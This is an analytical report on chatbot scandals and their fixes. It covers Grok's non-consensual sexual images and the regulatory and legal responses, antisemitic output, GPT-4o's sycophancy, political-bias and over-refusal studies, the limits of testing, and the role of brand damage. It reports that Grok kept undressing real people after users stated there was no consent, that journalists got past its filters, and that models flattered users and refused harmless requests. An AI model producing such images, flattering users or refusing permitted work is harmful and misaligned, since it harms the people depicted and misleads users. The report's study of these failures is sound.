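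To apply the editing block, the system has to recognise that a photograph shows a real person and that the result would be revealing, and it will sometimes get this wrong. It may also refuse harmless requests, such as from someone who wants to brighten their own holiday photo, but preventing this kind of abuse is worth that inconvenience. A more serious problem is that a rule about clothing misses images that are abusive for other reasons, such as the pose or injury in some of the pictures of children that Vergnolle describes. xAI needed other checks for those.

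xAI also restricted its separate Grok service in January, to stop people from generating or viewing images of real people in revealing clothes, as Ofcom wrote in October. The free app had been the largest gap in the paywall.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Where it applied | Government action shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 9 | Pictures for paying subscribers only | Grok's account on X | The Commission's condemnation and its order to keep documents; Ofcom's demand for an explanation |
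| January 14 | No editing of real people into revealing clothing | Grok's account on X | Bans in Indonesia and Malaysia; the British and Californian investigations |
| January 14 | No new images of real people in revealing clothing | Grok on X, in countries where they are illegal | The same |
| January | No making or viewing of images of real people in revealing clothing | The separate Grok service | Talks with Ofcom |
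| By October 14 | No pornographic pictures | The separate Grok service, for British users | Further talks with Ofcom |

On January 15, Ofcom called X's measures a "welcome development" but kept its investigation open, according to the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*

### What journalists got from Grok afterwards

Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said those people had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026). Chatbots usually have to infer a user's intent, but these users had stated the lack of consent, so a classifier that considered the meaning of the request should have blocked the images.

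In April, Grok was still undressing real people, according to NBC News reporting cited in Engadget's *Judge refuses xAI's request to stop a Minnesota law banning 'nudify' apps* (2026). In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated pictures still on Grok's platform. This is weaker evidence about whether the blocks worked, since Grok may have made some of the pictures before January, but it suggests that xAI had not removed all the old ones.

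None of these findings gives a failure rate, and a journalist who tries enough times will get past even a filter that stops 99% of requests. xAI maintains that its image tool, Grok Imagine, has "rigorous protections", and it has begun suing users it accuses of getting round them, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in xAI lawsuit*. xAI is right that determined users will defeat some of its checks, but that doesn't explain why Grok complied after users had told it there was no consent.

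### Blocking by country or changing the model

British law gave xAI little reason to protect people elsewhere. When Ofcom opened its investigation, it said that the Online Safety Act protects people in the UK and does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries can see. It added that platforms could protect British users without affecting anyone else, as nen.press' *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* reports.

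xAI later did this for pornography. By October, it had stopped people with British IP addresses (numbers that identify an internet connection and roughly where it is) from viewing, making or sharing pornographic pictures on the separate Grok service. It also prevented companion chatbots such as "Ani" from having sexually explicit conversations with British users. Blocking by country makes some sense here. The aim was to protect children in Britain from seeing pornography, and countries have different rules about who may see it.

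Geoblocking works much worse for pictures of real people, because it depends only on the location of the person making the picture. If a woman in Leeds posts a holiday photo, a British geoblock stops her neighbour from having Grok undress her, but it doesn't stop a stranger in a country without the block. The stranger can then post the result where her neighbour will see it. Only the worldwide block on editing could prevent this, and the reports from Reuters and NBC News suggest that xAI's safeguards were unreliable.

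xAI could train its image model not to produce sexual pictures at all, and that change would apply wherever anyone used the model. According to Virginia's lawsuit, most major AI developers had designed their products so that users could not make such pictures. But xAI would lose Grok's "spicy mode", which it marketed to attract customers and which Virginia describes as "built to produce nudity". To keep that mode, xAI has to allow sexual pictures of invented adults while blocking those of real people, and a filter can tell whether a picture is sexual more easily than whether the person in it is real.

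xAI could also train the model only to refuse to undress people in photographs that users supply, and leave invented characters alone. This would target the abuse directly without removing the adult feature. The changes known from January are restrictions on what people can do with Grok, and there is no public evidence that xAI retrained the image model.

### What became of the investigations

Ofcom's powers were narrower than its first announcement implied. On February 3 it concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert. It could investigate X, but it could not investigate the making of illegal pictures in the separate Grok service because of gaps in how the Online Safety Act covers chatbots. xAI still restricted that service after talks with Ofcom.

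Later that month, Ofcom announced an audit in which its researchers would test X and Grok with their own accounts and devices. In October it narrowed the case to concentrate on illegal content because X had fixed a fault in its age checks for pornography, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding.

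Ofcom's questions in January included whether X had assessed the risks before making significant changes to its service. The duty to do so resembles a release procedure imposed from outside the company. A serious assessment of a button that lets strangers edit any photograph would probably have identified this abuse, because it is a predictable use of the tool.

The EU's investigation, which also began in January, raises a similar question. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must assess the risks of their own services. X had published three annual risk reports by December 2026, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or closely enough connected to it. If the Commission agrees, X will find it harder to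 leave the chatbot out of future reports. On December 3 she was still waiting for the outcome.

California's inquiry appears to have produced no public result. On November 23, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under their consumer protection laws. Grok's maker, by then called SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" misused the tool and that it reports such users to the police. X's first response, in January, had also focused on the people making the requests.

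xAI made its main changes within ten days of Ofcom's first message, long before any regulator had reached a finding. The prospect of bans and large fines seems to have been enough. It was less effective at getting xAI to finish the job. The later restrictions that Ofcom listed in October dealt with pornography and children's access to it, while journalists had been reporting that Grok still sexualised real people.

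### New laws against undressing apps

Minnesota passed the first American state law against AI tools that undress people in photographs. It took effect on August 1, 2026, with a penalty of up to $500,000 each time someone makes such a picture with a company's product. xAI had sued three days earlier. The company said it did not object to preventing fake nude images of real people but argued that the law also restricted a wide range of protected speech. A district judge let the state enforce the law. On October 2, a federal appeals court paused the law in a one-sentence order without giving reasons, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*.

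The size of the penalty helps explain why xAI fought the law while describing its own protections as rigorous. Suppose people in Minnesota ask Grok to undress someone one million times, and its filters miss only one request in 10,000:

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × $500,000 = $50 million

Under such a law, a company could face ruinous costs even with an excellent filter. It would have a strong reason to remove the model's ability to undress people in photographs, or to stop offering image editing in the state.

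The EU wrote its ban with Grok in mind. The European Parliament announced in mid-January that it would seek one, and in March its committees approved a position by 101 votes to 9. The ban has applied since December 2. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), it covers systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual pictures of people without their consent, as well as systems sold without reasonable safety measures against producing either. The second category matters more for Grok because it is a general chatbot. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

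The ban applies to the AI system itself. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* points out that the Digital Services Act covers Grok because it is built into X, but does not cover a separate undressing app. xAI may not have to retrain anything to comply with the ban. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, lists safe prompt design and abuse detection among the safeguards a company can use, so an instruction and a classifier might be enough if they work. The Commission's guidelines on how the ban applies are still a draft, open for comment until January 8, 2027. Since the ban covers only the EU, xAI could legally offer a less restricted Grok in countries without similar laws.

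Nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban took effect, according to a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the authorities to enforce the AI Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

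## What do later tests say about whether the failures were fixed?

From August to October 2025, soon after Grok praised Hitler on X, the Anti-Defamation League tested how six companies' models responded to antisemitic and extremist material, and Grok came last. In a test of political even-handedness published that November, it came second. Other researchers found sycophancy across 11 models from seven developers, most of which had never had a scandal about it. These results show how the models compared with each other, but they are weaker evidence about whether the failures were fixed, because none of these testers gave the original requests to the same product before and after its maker changed it.

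### Hateful content

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) is an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. According to ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), its researchers held more than 25,000 chats with the models, acting like average users rather than people trying to cause trouble. The chats covered prejudice against Jews, prejudice against Zionists or Zionism, and extremism. The researchers asked survey questions, made open-ended requests, held multi-step conversations, and had the models summarise documents and interpret images. Both people and AI models graded the answers.

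An ADL director said in JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem* that models scored higher if they refused an antisemitic request and explained why. In one test, the researchers gave the models an article that denied the Holocaust and asked for a summary with talking points to support it.

Claude scored 80 out of 100 and Grok only 21, even though xAI had said in July that it had fixed the cause of the antisemitic posts. Meta's Llama also scored poorly, at 31, though it had not caused a comparable scandal.

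The score doesn't show whether Grok had improved or got worse since July. An earlier ADL study covered GPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude, according to The Jerusalem Post, so it provides no earlier Grok score for comparison.

Gizmodo reports that ADL gave Grok zero on five of 15 tests, presumably one for each combination of subject and task. Yet Grok got full marks on the survey questions about prejudice against Jews and nearly full marks on those about Zionism. It could evidently reject a prejudiced claim when asked about it directly, but often failed to object when the same sort of claim appeared inside another task. Something similar had happened in July, when Grok responded to abusive threads with more abuse. The weakness wasn't peculiar to Grok, since on average all the models did best on survey questions and worst on document summaries.

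ADL also counts hostility to Zionism as a form of antisemitism, which many people dispute, and its total score combines that hostility with topics like Holocaust denial. For readers who reject ADL's definition, the separate results for prejudice against Jews are more useful than the total.

### Political slant

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a test of political bias in its own product. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) also covers four models from competitors. The company wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. One request in a pair might ask for help defending the Democrats' healthcare policy and the other for help defending the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether a model had treated both sides with similar depth, engagement and evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one party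 and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.

The table sets Anthropic's results beside ADL's. The two organisations may have tested different versions of some models.

| Company | Even-handedness in Anthropic's test | ADL score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% | 49 |
| xAI | 96% | 21 |
| Anthropic | 94% and 95% (two models) | 80 |
| OpenAI | 89% | 57 |
| Meta | 66% | 31 |
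| DeepSeek | Not tested | 50 |

Differences in what the tests measure may explain why Grok did well in Anthropic's and badly in ADL's. A model that writes a persuasive essay for anyone who asks would do well in Anthropic's test because it helps both sides equally, but badly in ADL's because it would also supply talking points for Holocaust denial. Grok refused almost none of Anthropic's political requests, which fits this explanation.

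Anthropic had some advantages in its own test. It chose the definition of bias and used a Claude model as the grader. Claude also ran with its system prompt, which by then included instructions to be even-handed. Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts too, but GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any because Anthropic used only public prompts. Anthropic had found that prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness, so GPT-5's score may not match how ChatGPT behaves.

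Still, Anthropic published the test so others could rerun it, and reported that two competitors had scored slightly higher than Claude. It also checked the grading with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. The two AI graders differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama's low score therefore depends more on the choice of grader than the other models' scores do.

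OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) compares only the company's own models, including older ones. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that ranged from angry liberal through neutral to angry conservative. GPT-5's reasoning model graded the answers for bias on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is less biased. The worst scores OpenAI reports for its older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Angry liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity the most.

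One of the five kinds of bias OpenAI measured, amplifying the political stance in the user's question, is close to sycophancy. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o on this, as it had in OpenAI's tests for flattery. OpenAI asked old and new models the same questions, which is a good way to look for improvement and which neither ADL nor Anthropic did here. But GPT-5's reasoning model graded its own answers as well as those of the models it replaced.

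OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT answers have nothing to do with politics. If, hypothetically, one answer in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all answers would equal a tenth of the political ones.

Tests by other organisations are less reassuring. Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI models, scored the answers of four models on a seven-point political scale. Its *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* reports that GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 were all left of centre on average, with Claude and Grok closest to neutral. Grok was also the most likely to take extreme positions. An average can hide this, because a model that answers 1 to one question and 7 to another averages 4, the middle of the scale.

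In May 2026, Forum AI published the results of asking ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36% contained a factual error. The 90% combines three faults, so it can't be compared with the companies' figures for bias. OpenAI had excluded answers that depend on web searches from its test, and Anthropic's main score measured equal treatment of both parties rather than accuracy.

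### Sycophancy

The broadest of the independent studies measured how often models approve of what users have done. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. They used three sets of messages:

- 3,027 general requests for advice, which people had also answered;
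- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, all of them cases where the forum had decided that they were;
- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as deceiving someone or behaving irresponsibly.

Another language model sorted the replies, and the researchers calculated:

action endorsement rate = replies that explicitly approve ÷ (replies that explicitly approve + replies that explicitly don't)

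For the general requests, the rate among human advisers was 39%. The models' average was 47% higher, which probably means 47 percentage points, since the researchers' chart shows differences from the human rate. The models told 51% of the Reddit users that they were not at fault and approved of 47% of the harmful actions.

The formula leaves out every reply that took no clear side. For the general requests, only 885 of the typical model's 3,027 replies counted. The rate therefore describes how models lean when they take a side, not how often users get approval. The researchers also took their human answers from newspaper columnists and popular Reddit comments, which may be blunter than a friend would be.

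Even so, the Reddit result is hard to dismiss. The models took the writer's side about half the time, although strangers who had read the writer's own account had decided against the writer.

This average covers seven developers, so it can't show whether OpenAI's repair worked, but it does show that sycophancy was common well beyond OpenAI. Cheng and colleagues also ran two experiments with 1,604 people that help explain why. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic version became 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher for quality. Users in OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025 had also liked the flattering version of GPT-4o.

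In 2026 Anthropic analyzed 37,657 real conversations in which people had asked Claude for personal guidance, over three quarters of them about health, work, relationships or money. It used a classifier to check whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. According to the results Willison quotes, 9% of the conversations included sycophantic behavior, as did 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

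Anthropic's 25% and the 51% from the Reddit posts don't show that Claude had improved or that it flatters less than its competitors, because the samples are too different. Every Reddit user in the study had been in the wrong, according to the forum, whereas many people who ask Claude about a relationship have done nothing wrong, and agreeing with them isn't flattery. Anthropic also judged its own model with its own classifier. The differences between topics are more useful, because the same classifier produced all of them. They show that a test made up mostly of questions about careers and money would have missed the worst of the flattery.

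### Refusing harmless requests

There is less evidence on whether companies have fixed overcorrection. Al Hasan and Biswas tested downloadable models, not the companies' own chatbots. In Anthropic's test, which provides a partial comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3% of the political requests, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5%, and Llama 4 refused 9%, the highest rate of the six models. OpenAI also found that its models rarely refused political questions without good reason.

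Neither company's test covers the refusals that caused trouble earlier. Zo turned away users who mentioned being Muslim, Bing wouldn't explain what it was, and Gemini refused to draw a white couple. A test for this kind of fault needs pairs of requests that differ only in a sensitive word, like the two messages about bullying that the Quartz reporter sent to Zo.

The refusal rates also fit Al Hasan and Biswas's finding that refusing more doesn't make a model safer. Llama refused political requests most often but still came second to last in ADL's test.

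### What a test can miss

Outsiders often test a model through its API, the connection that other companies' software uses. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, tested Grok 4 this way in July 2025. According to OODA Loop's *xAI gave us early access to Grok 4*, it warned that the version on X might differ because consumer products usually add their own instructions.

If xAI's account is right, such instructions caused the July 8 posts and affected only Grok on X, so someone who tested Grok through the API that day would have found nothing unusual. Adding xAI's published prompt, as Anthropic later did with Grok 4, wouldn't have helped, because that prompt never contained the instructions xAI blamed. To reproduce the posts, a tester would have needed both those instructions and the abusive threads that Grok was reading.

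A test through the API can also miss a repair made in ChatGPT's system prompt. When OpenAI changed that prompt to reduce GPT-4o's flattery, Willison compared leaked copies and found that it had replaced a line about matching the user's "vibe" with an instruction to avoid flattery. OpenAI later said that the old line hadn't caused the problem. A tester who used GPT-4o without ChatGPT's prompt would have seen no change until OpenAI rolled back the model.

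Companies also replace their models too quickly for outsiders to compare versions. PolitiFact reports that Musk replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on July 9, the day after the worst posts. By the time ADL began testing in August, Grok had a new model and new instructions, and no outsider could tell which had changed its behavior. The faulty version of GPT-4o was in use for only a few days. Tay and Zo are no longer available. Researchers have studied long conversations with newer models, but they can't rerun the Bing of February 2023.

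A company will also naturally check the famous example first. If Gemini now draws the Founding Fathers correctly, Google may have fixed the general fault, or it may have fixed only the request journalists were most likely to try. Less famous subjects would make a better test, but none of the tests described here involved generating images. Journalists have retested Grok's image restrictions directly, and still got past them.

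Chance matters too, since a chatbot can answer the same question well nine times and badly the tenth. Suppose a model fails on a certain prompt in one reply out of four. The chance that it passes ten times in a row is

0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06

so a tester who tries ten times has about a 6% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Rare faults need far more attempts. To be 95% confident that a fault occurs in fewer than one reply in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 replies without a single failure. At that rate, a chatbot that answered the prompt a million times would still fail a thousand times, and one screenshot is enough for a scandal.

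### The study that would settle it

A convincing test of the July repairs to Grok, for example, would go like this:

1. Collect the original requests, along with the threads that Grok had read before it answered.
2. Write close variants, such as the same request in another language or about another group of people. Add harmless requests that use similar words, to catch overcorrection.
3. Send all of them many times through ordinary accounts on X to the faulty version, the repaired one and the version in use a year later, and record the dates.
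4. Do the same with competitors' chatbots over the same period.
5. Have people grade the answers without knowing which version wrote them.

If Grok passed the original requests but failed the variants, xAI would have fixed those requests without fixing the underlying fault. The test includes competitors because models may improve for reasons unrelated to any scandal. Suppose Grok's failure rate fell from 20% to 5% while its competitors' average fell from 10% to 4%. Grok would have improved by 15 percentage points and the others by 6, and the scandal and the repairs might explain the 9-point difference.

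A smaller ADL study, *Lost in Translation*, comes closest to this design. Between March 9 and 30, 2026, researchers used accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and recorded the versions as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1. They asked each chatbot eight questions about antisemitism and the war with Iran, ten times in English and ten times in Persian. (ADL gives the total as 800 answers, but these numbers would produce 640.) Grok's answers cited posts by X users, including someone who runs a Star Trek fan account, so the test captured some of the outside material that a test through the API can leave out.

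When the researchers asked in English whether Donald Trump was a "puppet for the Jews", Grok said there was no credible evidence for this and that the claim echoed antisemitic conspiracy theories. In Persian it hedged, saying in one answer that he was not a puppet "in the strictest sense". All four chatbots rejected antisemitism less readily in Persian, and ADL suggests that the Persian text they learned from contains less material that identifies and rejects it.

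Grok's English answers are a good sign for xAI, but part of the fault returned in Persian. The evidence is limited because ADL translated the Persian answers by machine and had a native speaker check only 20 of them. ADL also wrote new questions instead of reusing the July 2025 threads, and had no earlier version of Grok for comparison. xAI could make that comparison itself using the threads it recreated that month, and publish the failure rates.

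## How much of the change did damage to the brand cause?

In February 2023, Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after its Bard chatbot got a fact wrong in an advertisement. It lost nearly as much a year later over Gemini. Other companies suffered less. Bing and Grok gained users while people were mocking them, and xAI won a US defence contract six days after Grok praised Hitler. Embarrassment often determined when a company made a change and which fault it tackled first. It explains less about which techniques companies used, because most of them already existed and rivals were adopting them too.

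The argument that brand damage improves chatbots has three steps:

1. A viral failure makes people trust the company less.
2. The company loses money because users, customers or investors leave.
3. It therefore spends money on preventing the next failure.

A company that cares only about profit will pay for a safeguard when

reduction in the chance of a scandal × cost of a scandal > cost of the safeguard

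If a scandal would cost a company $1 billion and a new test would lower the chance of one from 15% to 5%, the test is worth up to $100 million. If scandals cost nothing, or bring in users, a company that considers only money has no reason to pay for the test. This calculation leaves out shame, which may matter a good deal to engineers whose chatbot has just praised Hitler but can't be measured from a company's accounts.

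### Alphabet's two falls

Bard made an error in its very first ad, according to *A robot's $100 billion error* (Bove, 2023). Bard suggested that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside our solar system, but another telescope had done so in 2004. Alphabet's shares fell 7.68% on February 8, 2023, from $107.64 to $99.37, according to IOL's *Google's parent company loses more than $100 billion* (2023).

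Google had other bad news besides the error. Microsoft had announced its new Bing the day before, and a Google event had just failed to impress. Inquirer's *Google stocks drop after AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in promo* (2023) attributed the fall to both the mistake and the event, which fed worries that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. It seems unlikely that a mistake about a telescope caused the whole $100 billion loss. By mid-May, the share price was higher than before the error.

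The Gemini case is easier to separate from other news. Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* reports that Alphabet's shares fell 5.4% in the days after Google paused pictures of people, which reduced the company's value from $1.798 trillion to $1.702 trillion. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell only 0.3% over the same days. Subtracting the market's fall gives

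−5.4% − (−0.3%) = −5.1%

or about $92 billion that the general market doesn't explain. Nairametrics (2024) noted that Alphabet had the largest percentage drop of any S&P 500 company worth more than $50 billion.

These shares also recovered. They were back above their old price by the second half of March, and in late April Alphabet was worth more than $2 trillion. The recovery makes a lasting loss of $92 billion unlikely, though the shares might have risen further without the scandal.

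Google paused Gemini's pictures of people on Thursday, February 22, and Alphabet's share price fell most steeply the following Monday. That fall can't have caused the pause, though Google may have feared one. The fall could have prompted the memo Sundar Pichai sent on Tuesday, which promised structural changes.

Bloomberg News' *Alphabet faces 'clear and present danger' of falling short in AI* (2024) reported that investors cared mainly about whether Alphabet could get AI right, and feared that a competitor would overtake it. The offensive pictures themselves may therefore not have been their main worry. A company could try to reassure such investors by testing its products more carefully, or by releasing impressive new ones sooner, which leaves less time for testing.

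Google's record suggests that large losses did little to prevent later embarrassments. It lost about $100 billion in market value over Bard's mistake, yet a year later it released Gemini's image generator. Eleven weeks after Pichai's memo, it released AI Overviews to all its search users in the United States. Better fact-checking would not have caught the problem with Gemini's pictures, which was different from Bard's mistake. Still, if large losses reliably made companies more careful about launches, Google should have been the most careful company in the industry by 2024.

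### Share prices after other AI failures

Two bad days at one company make a small sample. Economists use event studies to look for a pattern across many. They estimate how a share would normally have moved, given the market, and compare that with what it did:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over a few days. The subtraction for Gemini is a rough version of this that assumes Alphabet's stock normally moves exactly as the market does.

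*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. Share prices fell after the failures, and they fell more at small companies and in recent years. Accuracy failures had the largest effect, followed by safety, privacy and fairness. This fits Alphabet's fall after Bard's factual error. It also suggests that investors punish a company less when its chatbot insults minorities than when it gets facts wrong. Microsoft and Google are so large that a typical chatbot failure should barely move their shares.

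*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) found a much larger effect, an average cumulative abnormal return of −21.04%. But its sample was only five American firms, none of them a chatbot maker. If one firm had lost 80% for some other reason and the other four had lost 6.3% each, the average would be the same.

A third approach is to test whether shares more exposed to news about AI risks earn different returns over time. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) does this using 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025. Only news about misinformation had a consistent relationship with returns, and much of that news concerned regulation and policy, so the result gives little support to the idea that investors punish companies for embarrassing chatbots.

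Many companies warn investors that AI could damage their reputation, but they rarely report that it has. According to the National Law Review, 38% of S&P 500 companies mention a risk to their reputation from AI, more than mention any other AI risk. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) checked 307 AI incidents at 21 American companies against what each company filed with the securities regulator over the next 12 months. The filings identified four of the incidents and the legal consequences of three more. These tended to involve measurable losses or formal legal action. Zillow, a property company, reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported $478 million for its robotaxi company, Cruise.

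This silence is weak evidence that embarrassment costs companies little money. The law requires companies to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important, and $300 million is a small sum for Alphabet. Companies also have little wish to remind investors of embarrassing incidents.

Warning investors may even be an alternative to fixing the product, and a paragraph in an annual report costs much less than a red team. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that share prices react less to an incident if the company had already disclosed that kind of risk.

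### Users and customers

OpenAI and xAI had no publicly traded shares at the time of their scandals, so any damage to their brands would have to appear in data on users, customers and private investors. Most of the available figures show no such damage.

Microsoft announced on March 8, 2023 that Bing had passed 100 million daily users, less than three weeks after it capped the chatbot's conversations. About a third of the new version's daily users were new to Bing. Many of them may have come because of the publicity about Sydney, since people had rarely talked about Bing before.

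Grok did even better during the scandal over its sexualised images. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) puts Grok's share of daily users of chatbot apps at 12% in December 2025 and 15.2% in January 2026, its highest yet. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) cites another Apptopia measure, which shows Grok's American market share rising from 14% to 17.8%. VKTR reports that downloads surged at the start of January, just as news broke that Grok would undress people in images on request.

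Some people probably downloaded Grok to make such pictures. xAI's paywall may have added to the surge, because it covered Grok on X and left the separate app free. But Grok's share had been growing quickly all year, from 1.9% in January 2025 by the Reuters measure, so the scandal can't explain all of the increase. The figures are for the United States, and some of the strongest official reactions came from other countries.

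ChatGPT looks at first like a counterexample. Its share of the app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI's trouble with flattery fell in between. But Apptopia also estimates that the whole market grew by 152%. If the market was 100 at the start, it was 252 at the end, and ChatGPT's part of it went from

69.1 to 0.453 × 252 ≈ 114

an increase of about 65%. ChatGPT gained users more slowly than its competitors did. Apptopia attributes the lower share to capable new entrants. The users who protested most loudly at OpenAI that year wanted the flattering model back.

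On July 14, 2025, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI got contracts with the same ceiling. In January 2026, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, the day after the European Commission condemned Grok's images. Both deals must have taken weeks or months to negotiate, so the department and the investors had probably decided before the scandals, which evidently did not alarm them enough to back out publicly.

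App rankings count individuals, mostly people who use a chatbot for free. They don't capture a bank that drops Grok from its list of possible suppliers, though that bank's business might be worth more than a million free users. The figures also don't show how much faster Grok would have grown with a better reputation. Even so, they make it hard to argue that xAI had to fix Grok because its users were leaving.

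### Did the scandals cause the repairs?

A company can change something because of a scandal even if the scandal cost it little, because it may fear the next one more. Three checks help to tell whether it did:

1. Did the company give the incident as its reason?
2. Did the change come soon afterwards?
3. Did rivals without a similar scandal adopt the same technique?

A "yes" to either of the first two questions makes it more likely that the scandal caused the change. A "yes" to the question about rivals makes it less likely, because the company might have adopted the technique anyway.

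| Change | Company linked it to the incident | Time after the incident | Rivals did the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft capped Bing's conversations | Yes | Three days after Roose's conversation | Not as a remedy for drift; Anthropic used reminders |
| xAI published Grok's prompts | Yes | Days | Anthropic did; OpenAI and Google did not |
| Google tested pictures for historical errors | Indirectly | Within six months | Unknown |
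| OpenAI trained GPT-5 against sycophancy | Yes | Just over three months | Partly |
| xAI published a model card for Grok 4 | No known statement | Six weeks | Yes, before xAI |
| Microsoft set up its AI Red Team | No | About two years | Yes |

The turn limit and the published prompts are the changes that embarrassment most clearly caused. Both came within days, and few rivals saw any need for them. The red team and the model card look more like changes a large AI company would have made eventually.

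None of the checks is conclusive. Companies like to claim that they have learned from a mistake, as Microsoft's Kevin Scott did almost seven years after Tay. A change that follows a scandal may have been in preparation for months before it. Rivals may also adopt a technique because they saw another company's scandal.

The question about rivals can be hard to answer, as it is for sycophancy testing. In October 2023, 18 months before OpenAI's faulty update, Anthropic researchers published a study of sycophancy in several companies' assistants. They found that people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one, and so did models trained to predict people's preferences. OpenAI ran into much the same problem when it trained GPT-4o on thumbs-up clicks, and its release process had no test for sycophancy.

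The scandal did not produce the idea of testing for sycophancy. Other companies also worked on the problem without a scandal like OpenAI's. Anthropic told Claude not to flatter users in a prompt that came out about a month after the GPT-4o update, and xAI was reporting a sycophancy measurement by November 2025. One could conclude that OpenAI would have added such a test anyway.

But Breunig read Anthropic's new instruction as a response to OpenAI's trouble. If he was right, the scandal also changed Anthropic's behavior, so the check on rivals understates the scandal's effect. OpenAI most likely got the method from research and used it in its next major model because of the scandal. Otherwise, OpenAI might well have taken another year. That is a guess, but the company had already known about the risk for some time without writing the test.

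Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies start warning investors about a kind of risk after suffering it, and found that they rarely do. In 1,049 cases, a company had an AI incident without having disclosed the relevant kind of risk beforehand. Only 99 of those cases were followed by a filing that disclosed the risk or reported the incident, counting just the company's next filing. Instead, many companies began to disclose AI risks at around the same time, after the release of ChatGPT. A shared change in the industry explains this pattern better than each company's own incidents do.

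Other causes could also explain some of the change. Better models account for some of the progress, since Google would have replaced Imagen 2 eventually. Regulators had begun to act before xAI blocked users from undressing real people in images. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute similar changes at other companies to pressure from regulators, courts or the press. For example, Snap added safeguards to its My AI chatbot, and Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement.

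Paying customers were a less obvious cause, and in several cases they gave companies a reason to weaken a fix. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for subscribers, Microsoft exempted its workplace customers from the turn limit, and xAI kept a "spicy mode" that it used to attract customers.

### Avoiding screenshots or avoiding harm

Even when embarrassment causes a change, it may be the wrong one. Bad publicity hurts the brand, so a company has a reason to prevent bad publicity, which is not the same as preventing harm. Suppose one fault makes a chatbot recommend glue on pizza, and another makes it agree with lonely people that their families are against them. The glue recommendation gets millions of views and probably hurts almost nobody. The other fault can do serious damage, but the people it affects are unlikely to post about it and may not notice that anything is wrong. A company that sets its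 priorities by press coverage will fix the glue recommendation first.

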